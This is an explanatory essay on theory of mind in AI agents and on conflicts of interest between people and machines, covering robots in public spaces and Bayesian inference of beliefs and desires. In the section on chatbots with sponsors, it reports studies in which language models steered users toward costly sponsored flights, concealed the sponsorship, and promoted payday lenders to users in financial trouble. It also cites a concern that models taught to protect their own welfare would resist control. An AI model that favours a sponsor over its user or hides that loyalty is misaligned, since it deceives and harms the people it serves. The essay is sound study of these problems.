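# Theory of Mind in AI Agents and Conflicts of Interest Between Humans and Machines

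## What theory of mind means for people and for machines

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. A driver who sees a pedestrian staring at a phone near the kerb guesses that the pedestrian has not noticed the car, and brakes. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes, children and adults since the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up because they build agents that act for people, work beside them or bargain with them. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and it does badly at these tasks if it misjudges what a person wants or knows. The ability matters more when the agent's interests differ from the person's, because an agent that can tell what a person wants could use that knowledge to find a fair deal or to take advantage of them.

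The term "theory of mind" comes from an article about chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They credited an individual with a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The bananas hung too high, lay outside the bars, or were blocked by a box, which in one video was loaded with cement blocks. A trainer froze the tape, handed Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

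Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that the actor knew how to get it. They conceded that this experiment could not settle the matter. Sarah had often reached for things herself, and might have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Researchers in the field have had a version of that worry ever since, because a correct prediction does not show how the predictor arrived at it.

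The Sally-Anne test, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, checks whether a child can predict what someone with a false belief will do. The child watches a story with two dolls. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and while she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble actually is. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction needs both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about its location. She looks because she wants the marble, and a child who ignored her belief would predict the wrong place.

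Children can typically represent other minds by the age of four, but a younger child who fails the test may still have the ability. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites work in which three-year-olds did much better once experimenters removed the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside one's own knowledge. A more famous inference from the test is that autistic children lack the ability, an idea that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested with a puppet version in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, call that inference heavily flawed. They point to the rival view that autistic people understand one another fairly well, as non-autistic people do, but that each group has trouble understanding the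 other.

### Zero-, first- and second-order reasoning

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the order of theory of mind measures how deeply they are nested. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat with one bathroom, which Ana wants to use at half past seven tomorrow.

With zero-order reasoning, Ana uses only Ben's behaviour. He showers at 7:30 on working days and sleeps late on holidays. Tomorrow is a public holiday, so she expects the bathroom to be free.

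With first-order reasoning, she considers what Ben thinks. He has forgotten the holiday, believes he has to work and wants to be on time. She now expects to find him in the shower at 7:30. (The Sally-Anne test is a first-order problem too.)

With second-order reasoning, she considers what Ben thinks she thinks or wants. He heard her mention an early train, so he thinks she is planning on 7:30, and she expects him to get up at 7:15 to beat her to it. She can now also change his belief about her by telling him that she is taking a later train, which works whether or not it is true.

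The order of theory of mind required depends on who is doing the reasoning. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, illustrate nested reasoning with the sentence "Alice believes that Bob does not know about the surprise party". Alice needs only first-order theory of mind to hold that belief, while the person who attributes it to her needs second-order theory of mind.

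People can comfortably follow only a few levels of nested mental states. Premack and Woodruff estimated that people become uncomfortable at about four embeddings, and *Growing decision-making*, a 2026 paper on school-age children, reports that third-order reasoning emerges in late adolescence.

### Empathy, shortcuts and consciousness

Empathy, as neuroscientists commonly use the term, involves feeling. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) uses a definition with four conditions: a person has an emotional state, it resembles another person's state, it arose from observing or imagining that other state, and the person knows that the other is its source. Theory of mind does not require shared feeling, so a fraudster may know exactly what a lonely victim hopes to hear without feeling anything.

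Premack and Woodruff used "empathy" to mean asking "what would I do in that position?" instead of "what will this person do, given what they know?" They proposed telling the two apart by checking whether the prediction depends on who the other person is. If it doesn't, the predictor is only predicting what it would do itself. Attributing one's own preferences or knowledge to someone else in this way is usually called projection.

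One can also predict behaviour, or respond suitably to it, without representing anyone's mind. In *Submentalizing*, Heyes (2014) gave that name to general-purpose processes, such as shifts of attention, that produce behaviour resembling mind-reading. In her main example, a laboratory task, participants see a picture of a room containing dots and a human figure, the avatar, who faces one wall. They confirm as fast as they can how many dots they themselves can see, and they are slower when some dots are behind the avatar's back. Psychologists had taken this as evidence that people automatically work out what others see.

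Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues, in *Avatars and Arrows* (2014), gave 28 adults the same task with the avatar in some blocks and an arrow of matching size and colours in others. In the condition each participant completed first, the slowdown was about 77 milliseconds with the avatar and 79 with the arrow. Because an arrow cannot see, the more likely explanation is that anything that points draws attention to one side of the picture, and the number of dots there then interferes with judging the total.

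This did not fully settle the dispute, because other experimenters put barriers in front of the avatar, or goggles on it, and got mixed results. When the avatar could not see the dots, the slowdown sometimes vanished and sometimes remained. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, showed the picture before the number, so that participants had no pointing figure in front of them when they answered. The slowdown shrank for avatars and arrows alike. An effect on errors remained, but only when participants had to keep track of both their own perspective and the avatar's. Gardner and Thorn attribute this effect to the mental effort of selecting between perspectives, and found no independent sign of automatic mind-reading.

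The possibility of shortcuts matters even more for machines. Gurney describes simulations in which finite state machines, programs with a few internal states and simple rules for moving between them, evolve together until they coordinate, cooperate and fight. Hardly anyone would accept that these programs have a theory of mind, and if they don't, basic social behaviour does not require one.

Theory of mind is also separate from consciousness. To predict where Sally will look, a system has to represent her belief and use it, but the task doesn't specify that the system must experience anything. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), writing as sceptics, make this point in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*. Other researchers had found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, represent different people's beliefs in their internal activity. Yin and colleagues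 reply that this no more proves consciousness than face-selective neurons prove that a region of the brain experiences faces. That seems right, and it also means that a lack of experience would not show that the representations are missing.

### What a machine would need

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have built partial models without first defining the problem, and offers a definition in two steps. Call the machine the observer. It first needs a process *f* that takes an agent, or a class of agents, and returns a model *m* of how that agent works:

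*f* : classes of agents → models

The model then takes the current scene and returns what Cuzzolin calls insights:

*m* : environments → insights

An insight might be the agent's intention, its emotional state or its most likely next decision. A household robot, for example, could begin with a model for the class "people with office jobs" and later replace it with one for Ben alone. Given the scene "Tuesday, 7:10, alarm ringing", Ben's model would return "believes it is a working day" and "will want the bathroom at 7:30". Both *f* and *m* have a time index because the observer keeps learning.

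Cuzzolin sets eight requirements for the observer. It should update its models throughout its life and learn from both watching and interacting. When it has no evidence about someone, it should start by simulating them with its own thinking process. It should combine the two main accounts of human theory of mind, which are simulation theory (people use their own minds to model someone else's) and theory-theory (people form and test hypotheses, as scientists do). It should also seek evidence in ambiguous cases, handle nested beliefs, produce many kinds of insight, and represent its own uncertainty.

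The accompanying meta-model describes how to assemble these parts. The observer uses a simulation of itself as the starting point for a hybrid model of the other agent. It acts partly on the insights this model produces, and revises the model according to how accurate its predictions are. Understanding others is only one of the observer's many goals, and uncertainty about their minds can be a reason to act, for instance by asking a question.

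This is a useful outline of the problem, but the definition is very permissive because it doesn't specify what kind of insights it means. A program that maps scenes to expected movements, with no beliefs or wants in it, would seem to fit the two arrows. Cuzzolin says elsewhere that a theory of mind must explain why people act as they do, which separates it from merely forecasting a trajectory, but the formula doesn't include that condition.

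### Four misconceptions

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe four mistakes that they think AI researchers make, themselves included. They say they exaggerated these mistakes for the sake of argument.

Theory of mind seems to involve several abilities rather than a single module that a designer can add to a machine. For a healthcare robot, working out what a patient wants, noticing that he has moved to reach for something and detecting a lie about his medicine are quite different tasks. The human brain also seems to use several regions for such tasks. A review of 40 studies found a few core regions and many others that were active in only some of the tasks. Van der Meulen and colleagues tentatively suggest letting theory of mind arise from several social skills working together.

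Some social interactions don't need advanced theory of mind. A person asked by a colleague to open a window gets up out of habit, and wonders about the colleague's motives only after noticing that the colleague sits closer to it. Maia, a chess program trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without an explicit model of what the player is thinking. A sensible approach is to rely on habitual scripts and to reason about minds when a script fails.

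In Gurney's causal model, which has not yet been tested by simulation or experiment, reasoning about another mind can help only if the two sides have different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer. Conflicts of interest often meet this condition because each side knows its own limits and has a reason to hide them.

Theory of mind also varies between people. Heyes notes that American and Australian children grasp that opinions differ before they can tell knowledge from ignorance, while Chinese and Iranian children learn these in the reverse order. The gap between a person and a machine is wider, since a machine has different sensors, no hunger and no childhood. This complicates Cuzzolin's proposal to start from a simulation of the self, which requires the other agent to be similar enough. It is doubtful that a person is similar enough to a machine, and if not, the machine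 would be attributing its own states to the person.

The last misconception is that current systems already have theory of mind. Language models of the GPT-4 generation passed standard false-belief tests but often failed when researchers altered the stories. The question of what a test score means will outlast those results. Children's scores correlate with milestones in their social lives, but van der Meulen and colleagues knew of no comparable evidence for machines.

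### Whether the term fits

Yin and colleagues want researchers to stop asking whether an AI system "has" a theory of mind. In their view, such a system predicts behaviour by matching statistical patterns, while human theory of mind grows out of bodily experience, emotion and motives that bias reasoning. Using the same term for both encourages people to credit the machine with understanding it lacks. They propose studying how people and machines adapt to each other during real work instead.

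The warning about misplaced trust is a good one, but the argument about the concept is weaker because it makes embodied experience part of the definition, a condition Premack and Woodruff never imposed on Sarah. Yin and colleagues themselves allow that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour could count in "a narrow technical sense". The term is not settled for people either. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, a 2024 lexicon, reports that 90% of an expert panel accepted "mentalizing" as the name for the ability to attribute mental states, and recommends a narrower meaning for "theory of mind", the use of everyday psychological knowledge to think about minds.

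For conflicts of interest, the narrow technical sense of theory of mind is the one that matters. A person bargaining with a machine is affected by whether it represents what they want and believe, whether it revises that representation when they correct it, and how it uses the result. Van der Meulen and colleagues' distinction between behaviour and mechanism still matters, because a learned habit and a model of the person can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. If Ben's shifts move to the evening, a robot that has only memorised his morning routine will still keep the bathroom free for him at 7:30.

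### Three terms from game theory

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, supplies the vocabulary for interests.

- A **utility function** gives each outcome a number showing how much a party prefers it. Ben's might give 10 to a shower at 7:30, 6 to one at 8:00 and 0 to none at all.
- In a **mixed-motive situation** the parties can gain together but also compete over how the gain is divided. Ana and Ben both do better with a timetable than with a daily race to the door, but each wants the 7:30 slot.
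- An outcome is **Pareto-efficient** if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Leaving the bathroom empty at 7:30 while both of them wait is inefficient, because either could use it at no cost to the other.

Ben's 10 and Ana's 10 do not necessarily represent equal satisfaction, because each function describes only one party's preferences. Efficiency also does not determine who should go first, since it is Pareto-efficient to give the 7:30 slot to either Ana or Ben every day.

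## What counts as a conflict of interest between a person and a machine

*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which no available joint action gives every party its highest utility. A joint action is one action for each party, such as "Ana showers at 7:30 and Ben at 8:00". If Ana and Ben both want the bathroom at 7:30, they have a conflict of interest because no timetable gives both of them their first choice. The parties can be people, machines or a mixture.

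Write best(Ana) for the set of joint actions that give Ana her highest utility, and best(Ben) likewise. Ana and Ben have a conflict of interest if the two sets have no member in common:

best(Ana) ∩ best(Ben) = ∅

The formula printed in the chapter has this backwards and returns "true" when the sets overlap, but the prose is clear. These are sets because a party can have several equally good favourites. If Ben didn't care whether he showered at 7:30 or 8:00, his set would include the timetable that Ana likes best, and there would be no conflict.

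### Two vehicles at a bottleneck

Kampik and colleagues work through an example with two vehicles, A and B, that reach a narrow stretch of road at the same moment. Only one can enter at a time, and each can drive or wait. A needs 20 units of time to get through and B needs 10, so B loses more by waiting for A than A loses by waiting for B.

| Joint action | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
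| A drives, B waits | 1 | 0.8 |
| A waits, B drives | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Both drive and crash | −∞ | −∞ |

A and B each do best by going first, so they have a conflict of interest. It is very mild, since A loses 0.1 by waiting and B loses 0.2, and both would accept far larger losses to avoid a crash. The definition doesn't capture this because it depends only on each party's favourite outcome. It therefore doesn't distinguish a short delay at a bottleneck from a dispute in which one side stands to lose everything.

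The first definition also counts situations that hardly anyone would call a conflict. Suppose Ana would slightly enjoy having Ben cook for her every evening, and Ben would hate it. No joint action is best for both, but Ana has no claim on Ben's evenings. To exclude such cases, Kampik and colleagues add a second, "pragmatic" definition. Under this definition, rules based on shared values mark some joint actions as unacceptable, and a conflict exists only if, when each party pursues its own best outcome, no joint action is left that everyone accepts. In the bottleneck example, crashing and waiting forever are unacceptable, but either order of passing is acceptable.

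The pragmatic definition is easy to misapply. Vehicle A can check its preferred outcome, in which B goes second, find that it is acceptable to everyone, and drive. B can do the same with its own preferred outcome. The simplest version of the chapter's decision algorithm works this way, and the vehicles crash. To detect the conflict, each vehicle has to take into account what the other is about to do.

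Both definitions also take everyone's utility function as given, and Kampik and colleagues list full knowledge of the situation among their unrealistic assumptions. A real machine has only an estimate of what a person wants, so it can infer a conflict where there is none or miss a real one.

### Four situations that people run together

**Opposed preferences.** A care robot's goal is to get a patient to take his medicine, but the patient does not want to. Their preferences can conflict even when both know all the relevant facts and there are plenty of pills, because they rank the outcomes differently.

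**Disagreement about facts.** Ana wants the fastest way to work and tells her car to use the bridge. The car's navigation system also aims for the fastest route, but it has a report that the bridge is closed. The same route is best by both standards, so there is no conflict of interest under the definition, although an onlooker would see Ana and the system choose different routes.

When a conflict is over a **shared resource**, having more of that resource would resolve it. Ana and Ben don't object to each other's showers, so a second bathroom would end their dispute, and a wider road would end the one between the two vehicles. The conflict between the care robot and its patient is of a different kind, because more pills would not resolve it.

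Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers usually use "conflict of interest" to mean **divided loyalty**. An adviser who earns commission on one fund has a reason to recommend it over a better one. The conflict exists even if the advice is good, because it lies in the adviser's position. Under Kampik and colleagues' definition, this counts as a conflict only if the company paying the commission is included as a party. If the table contains only the client and an adviser whose stated goal is to help the client, their interests match perfectly.

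Real cases often combine competition for a resource with a factual error. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), people with mobility disabilities said they might come into conflict with delivery robots at kerb cuts, the short ramps between pavement and road. A wheelchair user and a robot that both need the ramp are competing for a resource. If the robot also treats the wheelchair user as someone who can easily step aside, it is making a factual error. Several participants expected to cope by backing up and leaving the pavement, and some by going onto grass or uneven ground.

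### Whose interest the machine has

The bottleneck table gives vehicle A a utility of 1 for driving first, but it doesn't specify whose utility that is, and there are at least four candidates.

One kind of interest a machine can have is an assigned objective. A cleaning robot that has to mop a hall "prefers" a clear floor in the sense that its program ranks that outcome higher, and the robot need not suffer when the floor stays dirty.

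Another interest is that of the owner or operator, such as an airport that wants clean floors or a delivery company that wants short trips. Linköping University (2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services complained about robotaxis blocking the road in emergencies. The conflict there is between the interests of the company, its passengers and whoever is waiting for the ambulance, since the robotaxi itself gains nothing from standing in the road.

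The machine may also be serving a different user. A delivery robot that asks a pedestrian to move is carrying a customer's order, so the dispute is partly between the pedestrian and the customer.

The last candidate is an interest of the machine's own, which can mean two things. The machine might pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, such as one it picked up in training. That goal would matter to anyone trying to predict the machine's behaviour, whether or not the machine can feel anything. Or things might go well or badly for the machine itself, in which case a fair compromise would have to count it as a party.

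Developers disagree about this second meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard) reports that in October 2026 the company banned sustained and needless cruelty towards them. The ban covers only extreme cases, and the company seems to think a small precaution makes sense under uncertainty. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, December 2026) reports that he also calls protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

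Suleyman's second argument does not depend on his first. Even if a model felt nothing, teaching it to protect its own welfare could give it a goal that conflicts with its users' goals. If models can suffer, their suffering would still matter despite the danger he describes. Nobody has a test that settles whether they can. The cases below don't depend on the answer, because a company's or another customer's interest is enough to explain the conflict in each.

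A person's interest can also be hard to identify, because what someone asks for today can differ from what is good for them over the years. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared two ways of using language models to vote on people's behalf. Some models imitated how people with given profiles would vote, and others weighed those people's long-term interests. The second group agreed more with experts on issues where there is an expert consensus, but on other issues they were more biased and often fell back on the model's default position. A machine meant to serve a person's long-term interests may therefore follow its own default positions instead.

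### Robots in shared spaces

The clearest everyday examples come from robots that clean and make deliveries in public places, although many incidents involving them are not conflicts of interest.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child walk towards a robot that is crossing their path. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived, but it stopped in front of them. They stopped too, waited a few seconds to see whether it was giving way, and then began to walk around it. Just then it set off again into the mother's new path, and she had to pull her child along to get past. The robot and the people misled each other by how they moved, but everyone could have had what they wanted, so there was no conflict of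 interest under Kampik and colleagues' definition.

In another clip, a robot was sweeping around a closed gate when a plane arrived and its passengers came out. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley, in the way of the crowd, until the cleaning supervisor drove it off. The robot and the passengers were in real competition for floor space. A subtle understanding of the passengers probably wouldn't have helped the robot much, since it could have got all the information it needed from the arrivals board. The cleaning staff deal with the problem by running the robots at night where possible, when there is enough space for everyone.

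In a third clip, a robot drove towards the gap between the first and second customers in a café queue. The customers moved apart to let it through, but it wiggled, stayed where it was, and eventually went round them. The robot responded to the queue as a set of obstacles with a gap, while the people in it understood it as an arrangement with a purpose. Brown and colleagues chose revealing clips, so their study shows how such trouble unfolds but not how often it occurs.

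Misreading a person can also make a robot yield too much. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) describes a robot and a pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides. The robot first predicts the pedestrian's path, then plans its own. Because the prediction ignores the robot's effect on the pedestrian, the robot expects them to walk straight through the middle and moves aside. A real pedestrian would probably have moved over a little, leaving room for both.

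For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, where people usually move out of the robots' way. The robots honked or played a recording ("Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass") when a person blocked them, but silently went round dogs, signs and boxes. One robot honked repeatedly at someone handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a phone, but quietly detoured around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin call the expectation that people will give way "robot privilege".

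The robots do use a fact about people here, namely that people respond to requests and dogs mostly don't. But that fact determines only who can be made to move, not whether the leaflet distributor or the lunch should have priority. The designers chose to give the lunch priority.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a small robot claimed the right of way at a door by its movements alone. People gave way about half the time. Babel and colleagues then developed fifteen ways for a cleaning robot to get someone to make way, including explaining its goal, pointing out the benefit of cooperating, joking, commanding and threatening. They tested these in two online experiments, one set in a train station with 61 participants and one in a home with 93. Friendly and neutral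 approaches worked better and were more acceptable than negative ones. Threats and commands provoked fear and resistance in some cases. Because the experiments were online, people hurrying to catch a real train may be less willing to make way than the participants were.

### Chatbots with sponsors

Divided loyalty is harder to notice than a conflict with a robot on the pavement, because the person may not know that a third party is involved. It is now a practical problem because chatbots carry advertising. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, note that OpenAI reported an annualised revenue of $1 billion from ChatGPT ads by the end of August 2026. OpenAI states that the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but a company that earns money from sponsors still has an incentive to steer users towards the sponsors' products, even when another product suits them better.

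In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when their instructions contain such an incentive. Each model played a travel-booking assistant whose standing instructions encouraged, but did not require, it to favour flights from certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could choose between a cheap one and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. They drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's preference for a particular airline would cancel out.

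Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time when details in the request suggested a well-off user and 49% of the time when the details suggested a poor one.

To find out how models weigh the two sides, the researchers told them the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and defined a utility for each party:

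U(user) = V − c/w

U(company) = B + r × c

Here V is what the flight is worth to the user, c is its price and w is the user's wealth, so the same price hurts a poor user more. B is the company's basic profit and r its commission rate. The probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight is then

P = σ( α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁ )

where c₀ is the price of the cheap flight, c₁ that of the sponsored one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated α, β and γ for each model. A high α means that the model leans towards the sponsor whatever the circumstances, a high β that it takes account of the cost to the user, and a high γ that it responds to the company's gain.

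Most models favoured the sponsor but gave some weight to the user's loss, and few responded consistently to the commission. This looks more like a general willingness to do what the instructions suggest, softened when the user seems unable to afford the purchase, than a calculated effort to maximise the company's profit. The softening could reflect concern about the cost to a poor user or a judgement that a poor user won't buy. On average, models recommended the expensive flight 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheap one, and 32% of the time when they could afford neither. That increase is hard to explain as concern for users' finances.

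Other experiments came closer to deception. When users asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in most trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but in about 65% of the cases where a model raised the alternative, it didn't reveal that the airline was a sponsor. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's instructions told it to promote payday lenders, which charge very high rates, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus suggested these lenders in at most 1% of trials, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

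The travel blog View from the Wing objected, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, that the models had merely followed instructions. It added that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, and that the experiment is no evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals steer their users in practice. The last point is correct and limits what anyone can conclude about real products. The point about instructions is a weaker defence of the models, because divided loyalty normally works the same way in people. A human adviser who pushes the house fund is often following instructions too. Obedience wasn't automatic either, since one model almost never promoted the lenders under the same instructions that led the others to do so.

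Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. Payday lenders came up in 958 of 1,000 trials with the former and in all 200 with the latter. (A keyword search did the counting, so it also caught the occasional warning against such lenders. A check of 30 replies put the resulting error below 2%.)

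The exact rates for flights are less reliable than the overall pattern because another language model judged what each reply recommended. Three judges gave rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same replies from the downloadable models. In an early attempt, one judge reached its text limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate fell to 4.7%.

The same study found a simple defence. Users who asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, and then for the cheapest acceptable one, got the sponsored flight in 1.0% of trials with the downloadable models and in none with the OpenAI models. Maier and colleagues credit the table, but the request also states what the user wants, which leaves no preference for the model to infer in the sponsor's favour. This defence works for someone who suspects a bias and knows their own criteria, but as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, it does little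 for a person in financial distress who is asking what to do.

Instructions from the company's side were less reliable. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight often more than 90% of the time.

### The case for theory of mind, in four premises

The hope that theory of mind will prevent or settle such conflicts rests on an argument with four premises:

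1. Conflicts between people and machines persist because each side misreads the other.
2. A partner model, meaning the machine's representation of what the person wants, believes and will accept, corrects the misreading.
3. The machine will use this model for the benefit of both.
4. The person will accept the result.

The argument needs all four, and they do not cover the same conflicts.

Misreading explains disagreements about facts almost by definition, and it explains the stand-off between the airport robot and the mother with her child. It can explain opposed preferences only where the opposition is partly imaginary, for instance if the patient refuses his medicine because of a side effect that another drug would avoid. In competition for a resource, it explains collisions and needless detours but not the shortage itself. Divided loyalty fits the first premise worst. A traveller who trusts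 a sponsored assistant has misread it, but the sponsor would keep paying even if the traveller fully understood the arrangement.

With a partner model, the machine could learn that Ana wrongly believes the bridge is open, that the patient objects to the side effect, or that the wheelchair user cannot step off the kerb. In cases of opposed preferences and scarce resources, this would help the machine find a better arrangement, though the parties would still want different things. Where the machine's loyalty is divided, the important error is in the person's picture of the machine, which a better model of the person does not correct. Sponsorship may even reduce the information available to the partner model. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation once ads arrived.

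The third premise is easiest to accept when the machine and the person already share an objective, as with Ana and her car. When their preferences are opposed or a resource is scarce, whether the premise holds depends on how much weight the designers gave to the person. The robots in Seoul show that a machine can use its knowledge of how people react to clear its way. The premise is hardest to accept when the machine has divided loyalties, because knowing what a customer can afford and will believe is also useful for selling to them.

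Acceptance matters in every kind of conflict, but it means something different in each. Ana has to believe the car's report about the bridge. The patient, or the person waiting at the bottleneck, has to put up with something less than their first choice. A customer may happily accept a sponsored assistant's recommendation without knowing about the sponsor, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the result was fair.

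## How a machine infers what a person believes and wants

A partner model can correct a misreading only if the machine can infer what a person wants and believes from what they do. This is hard because behaviour depends on both. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) describe Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway, or he may have known it was closed and come to put a book in the night drop box. They call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" because many combinations of belief and desire explain the same walk.

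Inverse planning is the best-known way to choose among these combinations. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) is an early statement of it. The machine reverses the process of planning, in which a person goes from beliefs and goals to actions. It estimates how likely a sensible person with each combination of belief and goal would be to act as this person did, and it favours the combinations that make the action likely.

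It does this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the pair before the person moved. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine multiplies the two terms for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to 1.

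The middle term needs a theory of how people choose. The usual one assumes that they are noisily rational:

P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp( β × value of the action, given belief and goal )

An action's value is how good the person would expect it to be, minus the effort it takes. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, and β sets how steeply. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the best option. If β is 2.2 and one of two options is better by 1 unit, the person picks it 90% of the time.

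### Tea or coffee

Suppose a kitchen has two cupboards, one with tea and one with coffee. The machine starts with a probability of 0.7 that the person wants tea and 0.3 that they want coffee. It also starts with a probability of 0.8 that they think the tea is on the left and the coffee on the right, and 0.2 that they think the reverse. Whichever drink they want, there is a 0.9 probability that they walk towards the cupboard where they believe it is. The person walks to the left cupboard.

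| Wants | Thinks the tea is on the | Prior | Chance of walking left | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | left | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.85 |
| Tea | right | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Coffee | left | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| Coffee | right | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.596, and 0.504 divided by 0.596 is about 0.85. So the person very probably wants tea and thinks it is on the left.

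Now suppose the machine knows the tea is on the right. It should say so and should not help open the left door. If the person wanted coffee after all, listening to the remark takes them only a second.

A machine that ignored beliefs would misjudge what the person wants. If it assumed that everyone knows where things are, it would put the probability that a person walking left wants coffee at about 0.79, and it would open the left door.

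Inferences about beliefs and desires also depend on each other. An observer can learn what someone wants from where they go only if it already knows something about what they believe. If the machine had no idea where the person thought the tea was (a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.8), seeing them walk would leave its probability that they wanted tea at 0.7.

### How closely the method matches human judgement

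*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compared a full version of this model, called Bayesian theory of mind, with people's own inferences. Participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find that truck behind the building, although it never appears in the animation.

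To reach the same conclusion, the model has to represent what the student can see and how it changes his mind. For a single action the calculation is

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

From right to left, this covers what the observer assumed at the start, what the student can see from where he stands, how what he sees changes his belief, and what he then does. The full model repeats the calculation at each step of the walk.

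Over 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with the average human rating at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs in a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were. They were only slightly higher, at 0.75 and 0.10, in a version that assumed walking took no effort. A formula without mental states, which used only the direction of movement and ten weights fitted to the participants' answers, did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

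In a second experiment, participants could not see the food carts and had to work out where each one stood from the customer's search. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement formula 0.61. A machine could use the same inference to learn about a room that only the person can see.

The high correlations measure agreement with onlookers rather than accuracy, since the student was a shape in an animation and had no actual lunch preferences. The results are good evidence about how people infer what others believe and want, but much weaker evidence that a machine using the method would be right about a real person.

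The model also depends on the person acting rationally. The researchers created 78 scenarios but excluded five in which the student took a needlessly long route, because no belief or desire made that route rational. Baker and colleagues had kept such cases in their main comparison in 2011, and those cases accounted for most of the model's largest errors.

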